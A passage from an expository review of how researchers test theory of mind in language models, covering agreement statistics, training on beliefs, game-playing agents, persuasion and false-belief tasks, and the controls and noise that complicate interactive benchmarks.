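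The researchers measured agreement among the rankings with Kendall's W. If n people rank k versions, R₁, …, R_k are the sums of the ranks that each version received, and m is the average of those sums, then

W = 12 × [(R₁ − m)² + … + (R_k − m)²] / [n² × (k³ − k)].

If three people all rank four versions in the same order, the sums are 3, 6, 9 and 12, and W is 1. If the sums are all equal, W is 0. Gong and colleagues found a W of 0.015 for GPT-4o and 0.004 for Llama. Fifty people ranking at random would produce a W of about 0.02 on average, so the participants agreed no more than they would by chance.

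The participants may still have seen differences between the replies, because W would also be 0 if half of them had ranked the versions in one order and the other half in reverse. Their comments suggest that their tastes differed. Some wanted sympathy before advice, while others found sympathetic replies too long and preferred a list of things to do. Several complained that the models offered solutions before asking any questions.

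The study could also have missed a modest preference. Gong and colleagues chose the number of participants so that they would probably detect a W of 0.10. With four versions, that corresponds to each modified GPT-4o beating the original in about 70% of comparisons, if the modified versions are equally good. A 55% preference for the modified versions would give a W of only about 0.006. Also, from the second round on, each version was continuing an exchange that another version might have started, which would hide any advantage that builds up over several turns.

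### What the null result can show

A null result has at least three possible explanations. The methods may not have raised the fixed-test scores by much, the higher scores may not have reflected better reasoning about minds, or the interactive tasks may not have needed such reasoning.

Most of the modified models improved little, if at all, on the first-person tests, so we would hardly expect them to improve visibly in conversation. GPT-4o gained at most three points on first-person Hi-ToM, and perspective-taking slightly lowered both models' scores on a first-person version of ToMi. The exception is Llama with reinforcement learning, which rose from 60.5% to 80.6% on first-person ToMi. Its ChatBench score and its overall support rating on MentalChat16K barely changed, and its ethics ratings fell. This model is the study's best evidence that a large gain on a fixed test can fail to help in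 conversation.

The second explanation fits what Sarangi and Salam found. The third is plausible for mathematics, where an assistant that solves the problem correctly can usually help without knowing much about the user. A full-information condition, which tells the assistant what the user believes, would test this. If that doesn't improve the result, better inference of beliefs can't improve it either.

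Some tasks also had too few items to detect a useful gain. With 100 coding problems, for example, a rise from 50 solved to 60 would not have been statistically significant. The base models date from 2024, and newer models might benefit more from the same training. The study gives good reason to doubt that training on stories about moved objects makes an assistant noticeably better, but it provides much less evidence about whether an assistant that really understood its users better would help them more.

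### Training a model to use the belief

BASIS is a better place to look for a benefit, because Ruan and colleagues had already shown that giving models the user's true belief generally improved their solutions there. They also trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 6,522 similar cases. The model had to state what the user believed and what kind of person the user was before offering a solution, and its reward was

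0.1 × format + 0.25 × belief + 0.25 × user profile + 0.4 × solution.

Unlike the training in Gong and colleagues' study, this rewards the model for what it does with a belief as well as for naming it. These are the solution scores out of 100:

| Subject | No earlier conversation | After training | Ten turns of conversation | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 11.9 | 15.7 | 47.5 | 58.3 |
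| Culture | 7.5 | 10.4 | 24.8 | 33.8 |
| Software | 8.4 | 11.3 | 25.7 | 33.7 |
| Education | 16.6 | 23.1 | 28.5 | 38.7 |

In one software case, a developer blamed a failed database connection on incorrect file paths for its security certificates. The untrained model helped tidy up the paths. The trained model detected that the program never passed the security settings on, and proposed passing them explicitly.

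The training set contained no cases about culture, so the improvement carried over to a new subject. But the rewards matched the benchmark's scores, so the training shares the benchmark's weaknesses. The model may have learned to look for a mistake in any request, and it never had to deal with a user's reaction to its advice. To find out whether the belief reward mattered, researchers would need to compare this model with one rewarded only for its solutions.

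### Training by playing

*EpiAgent* (2026) includes a comparison of this kind, in two games where the players do react. A small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, played both sides of a price negotiation and of a simplified poker game. Each player had a hidden persona that affected how it bargained or bet. On each turn, the model guessed the opponent's persona, then chose an action based on the guess.

The model's reward was the logarithm of the probability its guess assigned to what happened next, adjusted for length. No label marked the guess as right or wrong. ToMnet's training used the same logarithm as a penalty, but ToMnet only observed and did not act. Here, training alternated between improving the guesses and improving the choice of action, so the model was trained to act on its own predictions.

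When the model trained only its choice of action and left the guessing untrained, it averaged 0.204 points in bargaining and 0.031 in poker. Training the guesses too raised this to 0.321 and 0.091. *EpiAgent* also replaced the trained model's guesses to see whether they made a difference:

| Guess about the opponent | Bargaining, first role | Bargaining, second role | Poker, first role | Poker, second role |
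|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.009 | 0.406 | 0.049 | 0.091 |
| The model's own | 0.160 | 0.429 | 0.181 | 0.172 |
| Correct | 0.197 | 0.506 | 0.232 | 0.195 |

Better guesses led to better results in both games and both roles, though in the second bargaining role the model's own guesses were hardly better than random ones. This is more direct evidence of a useful belief than anything in the fixed-test studies, because the belief was the only part of the model that changed.

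The evidence for transfer is narrower. The trained model beat opponents that used other methods of choosing moves, but they all ran on the same underlying language model as it did. It never played a different game or a person. The reward also relies on the model's own estimate of what an opponent with a given persona would do. This is reasonable when the opponent is a copy of the model, but the estimate could be badly wrong for a human.

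Other researchers are extending this kind of training to conversation. Like *EpiAgent*, *One Model, All Roles* (2026) has one model play every part, and it applies this approach to social dialogue. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) trains models with simulated users. Gong and colleagues cite *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (2025) as evidence that building theory of mind into agents can make their dialogues more effective, including over long exchanges.

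A fair comparison would train one copy of a base model on labelled stories and another through interaction, using the same amount of computing for each, then have both work with unfamiliar people. Gong and colleagues trained on stories and tested with people, while *EpiAgent* trained through interaction but tested only against programs.

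## Does success in interaction require inferring mental states?

If researchers made that comparison and the model trained through interaction worked better with unfamiliar people, it might still have done so without knowing what any of them believed, because good habits, such as asking before acting, can help a lot. If it did worse, it might have understood them well and then planned badly. Both objections apply to interactive tests in general. The first appears in the title of a paper, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026).

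### Playing well without a model of a mind

In an experiment published in 2000, low-ranking chimpanzees got more food when a dominant rival couldn't see some of it. Labash and colleagues recreated this contest in a small grid. The learning agent gains 1,000 points for eating food that the dominant agent can't see, loses 1,000 for eating food that the dominant agent can see, and loses 0.1 for each step. After 20 million steps of training, the best kind of agent chose correctly in 93.4% of the cases where it should eat the food and 99.3% of the cases where it should leave it alone.

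A learner can solve this task without representing its rival as something that sees, because the grid has no obstacles and the dominant agent sees a long way across the whole area in front of it. If the dominant agent faces north, it sees the food unless the food lies to the south. The learner therefore needs only the rival's position and direction and the food's position, even though success looks like taking the rival's perspective. Labash and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the chimpanzees solved the problem without being trained on it. As in ToMnet's grid, adding walls would help to distinguish perspective-taking from a rule based on positions and direction.

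Aru and colleagues have the same doubt about games that seem to require much more. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player might predict whether its partner will cooperate, or it might play tit-for-tat and copy the partner's last move, which a program can do by remembering that one move. With the payoffs that Riemer and colleagues used, two tit-for-tat players earn 80 points each over ten rounds. Against a partner who always defects, tit-for-tat earns 45 of a possible 50.

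Tit-for-tat earns 80 points against a partner who always cooperates, while constant defection would earn 100. A tester who included such a partner would see that the player hadn't fully adapted.

Hanabi, the card game in which players see every hand except their own, is harder to reduce to one rule, but Aru and colleagues argue that it still has statistical regularities a trained agent can exploit. If partners in training nearly always give hints about cards that are ready to play, an agent can learn to play whichever card a hint singles out without inferring why its partner gave the hint. This would fit such agents' poor results with unfamiliar partners, but those results don't prove it, since a player who reasoned about hints could also misread a stranger with different conventions.

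Aru and colleagues don't think a more complex game solves the problem by itself. SymmToM, the grid game about sharing information, is an example, because a fixed routine beat every trained agent in the six-piece version.

### Playing badly for other reasons

An agent can also score poorly for reasons other than a poor understanding of others. Labash and colleagues gave some agents a map-like view of the grid and others a first-person view. When the network only had to classify whether the rival could see the food, it passed 90% accuracy after four rounds of training with the map-like view, but reached only about 83% after twenty with the first-person view. When the agent had to walk to the food, agents with a first-person view that also moved relative to the way they were facing did well, and those with the map-like view did much worse.

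Labash and colleagues then applied linear probes to the agents' networks. In three of the four kinds of agent, the probes could reliably decode whether the rival saw the food, although only one kind had learned the task well. At least two kinds therefore carried the relevant information but performed poorly because they had trouble turning it into moves.

Both problems appear together in the diagnostic tests that Sclar and colleagues ran on their SymmToM agents. They controlled or froze all the agents except one and watched where that one went. In the memory test, it should walk to one agent if it remembers hearing a certain piece of information, and to another if it doesn't. In the unheard-exchange test, it has to work out what two distant agents told each other. In the meeting test, which Sclar and colleagues call a test of second-order theory of mind, another agent sets off towards a corner,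 and the tested agent should head for the same corner to meet it.

| Agent | Memory | Unheard exchange | Meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0% | 0% | 74% |
| General-purpose memory | 0% | 6% | 74% |
| Table, greedy | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| Table, estimated probabilities | 23% | 8% | 69% |
| Everyone's knowledge revealed | 0% | 0% | 76% |

The first two columns come from the small grid. On the large grid, no agent passed either test.

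The scores on the meeting test are the most impressive, but they have the least to do with inferring mental states. Agents without memory did about as well as agents that were told what everyone knew. The best untrained agents passed only 33% of the time, so training taught the agents something, but it can't have been how to keep track of knowledge. Sclar and colleagues suspect that the other agent's movement served as feedback. An agent that headed the way the other one was going would probably pass.

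On the other two tests, the agents that were told everything never succeeded. In the memory test, they always walked to the wrong agent, although that agent would still earn them something. Lack of knowledge can't explain these failures, so a low score on these tests is not evidence that an agent lacks theory of mind.

### Behaviour or computation

Riemer and colleagues judge a model by whether it adapts its behaviour to its partner. Their measure, regret, does not depend on how the player chose its moves. The agent that uses geometry to avoid food therefore succeeds by this standard.

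Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, argue that researchers disagree about theory of mind in language models partly because they mean different things by it. Some ask whether a model gives the same answers as people, while others ask whether it reaches them by the same computation. Hu and colleagues imagine an engineer who hears that children and animals show they recognise themselves in a mirror by touching a red dot on their forehead. The engineer programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it sees a red dot. The robot passes the test without recognising itself, but that doesn't make the test useless for children.

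Hu and colleagues prefer to test the computation. But psychologists haven't agreed on what the human computation is, so there is no agreed standard yet for a machine to match. People may have a theory of how mental states cause actions and reason backwards from the action. They may imagine themselves in the other person's place. Or they may go straight from visible features to a mental state.

The computation matters in practice because it determines what a system does in cases nobody has tested. If an AI shop assistant always meets the same few kinds of customer, its owner may only need to watch how it behaves. But predicting how it will treat a new kind of customer requires knowing what it is responding to.

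A model's behaviour on well-chosen cases can give evidence about whether it succeeds by inferring mental states. With AGENT, a benchmark that Hu and colleagues recommend, testers can train a model on scenes in which a character saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking around a pit, then test it on scenes in which a character goes through a hole in a barrier. The character is still saving effort, but a rule about bridges no longer helps the model.

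Aru and colleagues would rather look inside the network, and they suggest starting with agents trained on games such as hide-and-seek or capture the flag. This would give the most direct evidence, but researchers can't collect it for commercial models whose makers keep the internal workings private.

### Controls that narrow the doubt

Every interactive test requires abilities unrelated to inferring mental states, such as remembering the rules or finding a room. Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers state these requirements and add control conditions to check whether a model can meet them. They also recommend testing people rather than assuming people would succeed. Citing a later part of Strachan and colleagues' work, they note that people, too, did worse on the altered stories with transparent containers, although models did much worse than people.

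The most useful control is a full-information condition. In a hypothetical example, two agents each complete 30% of their tasks when their partners' knowledge is hidden.

| Agent | Knowledge hidden | Knowledge revealed | Hidden ÷ revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 35% | 0.86 |
| B | 30% | 90% | 0.33 |

Agent A fails most tasks even when it has nothing left to find out, so it needs to get better at planning. Agent B can do nearly everything once it knows what its partners know, and its trouble is finding that out. If no task can be done by luck, we can write

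score when hidden = score when revealed × success at finding out,

which gives the last column. A tester who saw only the 30% would have treated the two agents as the same.

Juneja and colleagues use this control to select tasks for EnactToM, their simulated household. When they turned it off, 51% of the tasks were physically impossible even with full information. Failures on those tasks could have been mistaken for failures to understand a partner.

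The check doesn't rule out every other cause of failure. Revealing all the information makes most messages unnecessary, so an agent that passes with full information may later fail because it budgets its messages badly. A task that one model can carry out may also be too hard for a weaker one, a problem Juneja and colleagues list for future work.

A tester can also ask the agent what its partner believes. EnactToM asks only at the end of an episode, which is too late, but asking earlier may alert the agent to something it had overlooked. Since the agent is a program, the tester can avoid this by copying it mid-episode, questioning the copy and letting the original continue.

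A tester can check whether an agent takes into account what its partner knows by changing only that knowledge. If one partner saw a marble move and another didn't, but everything else is the same, the agent should treat them differently. If it treats them the same, it isn't taking their knowledge into account, however well it scores.

### Persuading a partner who answers every question

In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) built a full-information condition into a game called MindGames. A persuader and a target, each with their own likes and dislikes, choose among three proposals. The persuader knows all the effects of each proposal, while the target lacks four pieces of information. The persuader cannot lie, and wins if the target chooses the persuader's favourite.

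In one game, the persuader wants the target to choose proposal A, but the target leans towards C and dislikes fast development. If the persuader reveals that A slows development and C speeds it up, the target switches to A. But if the persuader also reveals that B slows development and increases public trust, which the target likes, the target chooses B. In general, the persuader has to reveal two particular pieces of information and withhold the rest.

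The target is a scripted program that takes everything at face value and describes its knowledge and preferences whenever asked. The persuader sees these from the start in the revealed condition but has to ask about them in the hidden condition.

| Persuader | Revealed | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 124 people | 22% | 29% |
| OpenAI's o1-preview | 78% | Between 10% and 20% |

Moore and colleagues are inconsistent about how o1-preview scored when the target's mental states were hidden, but they found that it did no better than chance, which they set at 10%. The model won most games when it knew those mental states, so its difficulty in the hidden condition wasn't in choosing what to reveal.

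In the transcripts, the model instead revealed an average of 2.3 pieces of information in its first message, compared with 0.5 for people. People asked about everything the target knew and wanted in about 40% of games, but no model did so in more than 23%. People's success rate rose from 0% on the first turn to 29% by the eighth, while the models did about as well with one message as with eight.

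Moore and colleagues conclude that the models lack the kind of causal understanding of others that leads people to ask questions. Their follow-up tests suggest a narrower failure. When o1-preview had to choose on each turn between revealing something and asking something, it won 80% of games, the same share as when it was given the target's mental states at the start. Showing it a completed example game raised its win rate to 60%, but a hint that it could ask about preferences didn't help. So the model could ask questions and interpret and use the answers, but it rarely began asking on its own. Each of these variants had only 20 games, and o1-preview dates from 2024.

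Revealing the target's mental states isolates planning only if it doesn't make the task harder to follow, and the human scores suggest that it might. People did slightly worse when they were given this information, and dividing 29 by 22 puts their success rate at finding it out themselves above 100%, which is impossible. The extra text may have confused them. A persuader may have to keep track of up to seventeen pieces of information, and Moore and colleagues suspect that many participants never fully understood the instructions. Some participants never won, and others won nearly every time.

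### Arranging what someone believes

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf et al., 2026) reverses the false-belief task. The model gets a list of beliefs that characters should end up with, and has to produce them by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. To make Sally falsely believe that the marble is in the basket, the model could put it there while she watches, send her out, and then move it to the box.

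There are 600 such tasks, some with beliefs about beliefs and some with several goals. For each one, Slater and colleagues also wrote a matching version, made up of a story in which the goals are met and questions about the result. A model passes this version only if it answers all the questions correctly. We can therefore compare how well a model answers questions with how well it acts when the beliefs involved are the same, and see whether one predicts the other. The table covers the 440 tasks with false beliefs, and its percentages are calculated from the published counts.

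| Model | Answered correctly | Acted correctly | Acted correctly, if answers right | Acted correctly, if answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% | 82% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% | 38% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% | 36% | 23% |

The four models were nearly equal at answering the questions but differed widely in how well they acted. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered best, was the worst at acting. Ranking the models by their answers alone would have almost reversed their order on acting.

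GPT-5's answers, unlike those of the other models, are a poor predictor of its actions. It produced the right beliefs in 73% of the tasks whose questions it got wrong. It passed 74 tasks only in the acting version and 62 only in the question version. One explanation is that it has been trained as an agent and handles actions better than questions. Another is that the acting version is simpler, because the model can choose the easiest way to produce a belief, while in the question version it has to follow a story that someone else arranged.

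A model could also succeed at the task by following a recipe, without considering what anyone thinks. "Show it, send them out, move it" produces a false belief about almost any object in any room. Slater and colleagues say that their results don't rule out such shortcuts. Combined goals and beliefs about beliefs make a single recipe less useful, but to rule out shortcuts the researchers would need tasks in which the usual recipe fails, such as one where Sally can see through the door.

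GPT-5 did better than the people in the study, who each tried 15 tasks. The comparison is rough because people dragged pictures on a screen while the models gave written commands, and because anyone who failed two easy practice tasks couldn't take part.

### Choosing the same word

A Schelling point is a choice that people settle on without talking because it stands out to all of them. Two friends who lose each other in a city, for example, might both go to the main station. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to vary only what a partner knows. Two models, each with a profession, see the same four words and try to pick the same one. One word fits the first player's profession, one fits the second's, one fits both loosely, and one is a common word that fits neither.

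As an illustration, take a chef and a gardener with the words "saucepan", "spade", "herbs" and "house".

| Who knows the other's profession | Best choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both players | Herbs | Both can see that it suits them both |
| Only the chef | Spade | The gardener knows only one profession, and the chef knows this |
| Neither player | House | Neither can expect the other to favour a professional word |

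Both players learn who knows what, and a player that ignores this can't do well in all three conditions. A player that always picks the neutral word succeeds only in the last condition. One that picks its partner's word when it knows the partner's profession, and its own word otherwise, succeeds only in the second. Rocca and colleagues acknowledge that models can pass the first condition without theory of mind, by finding the word that fits both professions. A high score there is therefore little evidence of theory of mind unless the model also does well in the other two.

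Of 14 models, only Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly almost every time in the first two conditions. Most of the others succeeded about 20% to 30% of the time in the second, and usually failed because the player who knew both professions acted as if its partner knew them too. When neither player knew anything, nearly all the models failed, and even Gemini struggled, unless the prompt told them to think about what the other player knew.

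This design is the best controlled of the three, because it changes only what the partner and the player know. Success still doesn't prove that a model infers mental states. Each model played with a copy of itself, and two copies may agree because they share the same tendencies. A model trained on the game could also memorize the three answers in the table. Pairing different models would address the first problem, and testing new arrangements of knowledge would address the second.

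### Stand-ins, judges and noise

All three designs use programs as partners, so the results may reflect how the programs behave more than how people do. Moore and colleagues' target always answers honestly when someone asks what it wants, but a colleague or customer might not. Slater and colleagues' characters go wherever the model sends them. Both teams say real people would be less predictable.

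Artificial partners can also distort a test's results by not rewarding habits that might be useful with real people. People playing MindGames kept asking about the target's views even when these were already on the screen. This gains nothing with the scripted target, but Moore and colleagues suggest that it may be sensible with real people, who could feel ignored if they aren't asked, or could change their minds.

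The frozen agents in SymmToM caused a different problem. The tested agents had trained only with moving partners, and Sclar and colleagues point out that an agent might take a motionless partner as a sign that meeting it was pointless. The tested agents mostly failed the two tests with frozen partners and mostly passed the one with a moving partner. The tests also differ in other ways, so these results don't isolate the effect of freezing the partner, but holding a partner still to control the experiment may change the behaviour being measured.

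AI models also do much of the marking. In MindGames, GPT-4o checks whether each message asks a question or reveals a fact, so its mistakes count against the persuader. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the scenarios for the word game, judged the players' written reasoning and was also the best player. The main score doesn't need a judge, since it depends only on whether two words match, but Gemini chose which word suits both professions when it wrote the scenarios. Kimi-K2.5 helped select the tasks for EnactToM and was then tested on them.

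Interactive scores are noisy because a small early difference can change the rest of the interaction. In EnactToM's standard half, Gemini Pro completed 62.5% of tasks at least once in three attempts but 12.5% all three times. In SymmToM, one of nine copies of the same agent passed the memory test every time, but the nine averaged 23%. The word game has ten scenarios, so one game changes a model's score for one condition and prompt by ten points.

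Slater and colleagues report that models vary more than people across five settings, such as a hospital and a wedding, and suggest that models may rely more on associations between words. But the false-belief results are weak evidence that the setting affects GPT-5's performance. With 88 false-belief tasks in each setting and a pass rate near 80%, chance alone would produce a variance of about 0.8 × 0.2 / 88 = 0.0018 if the results were independent, and GPT-5's variance was 0.0017. Chance may account for less than this because every setting used the same underlying goals.

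More repetitions would help, but they take a lot of computing or money. Sclar and colleagues used about 4,500 hours of computing on teams of three and four small agents and didn't have enough for larger teams. Slater and colleagues paid 40 people at least £7.20 each to get one human attempt at each task. A benchmark that needs hundreds of conversations with people for every new model would cost far more, and few groups could repeat it.

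Comparing results over time is also difficult. Because EnactToM's tasks get harder as models improve, a lower score next year might mean a worse model or a harder set of tasks. Juneja and colleagues recommend keeping the old tasks for comparison, but the agents' teammates are also models, so they could still change.
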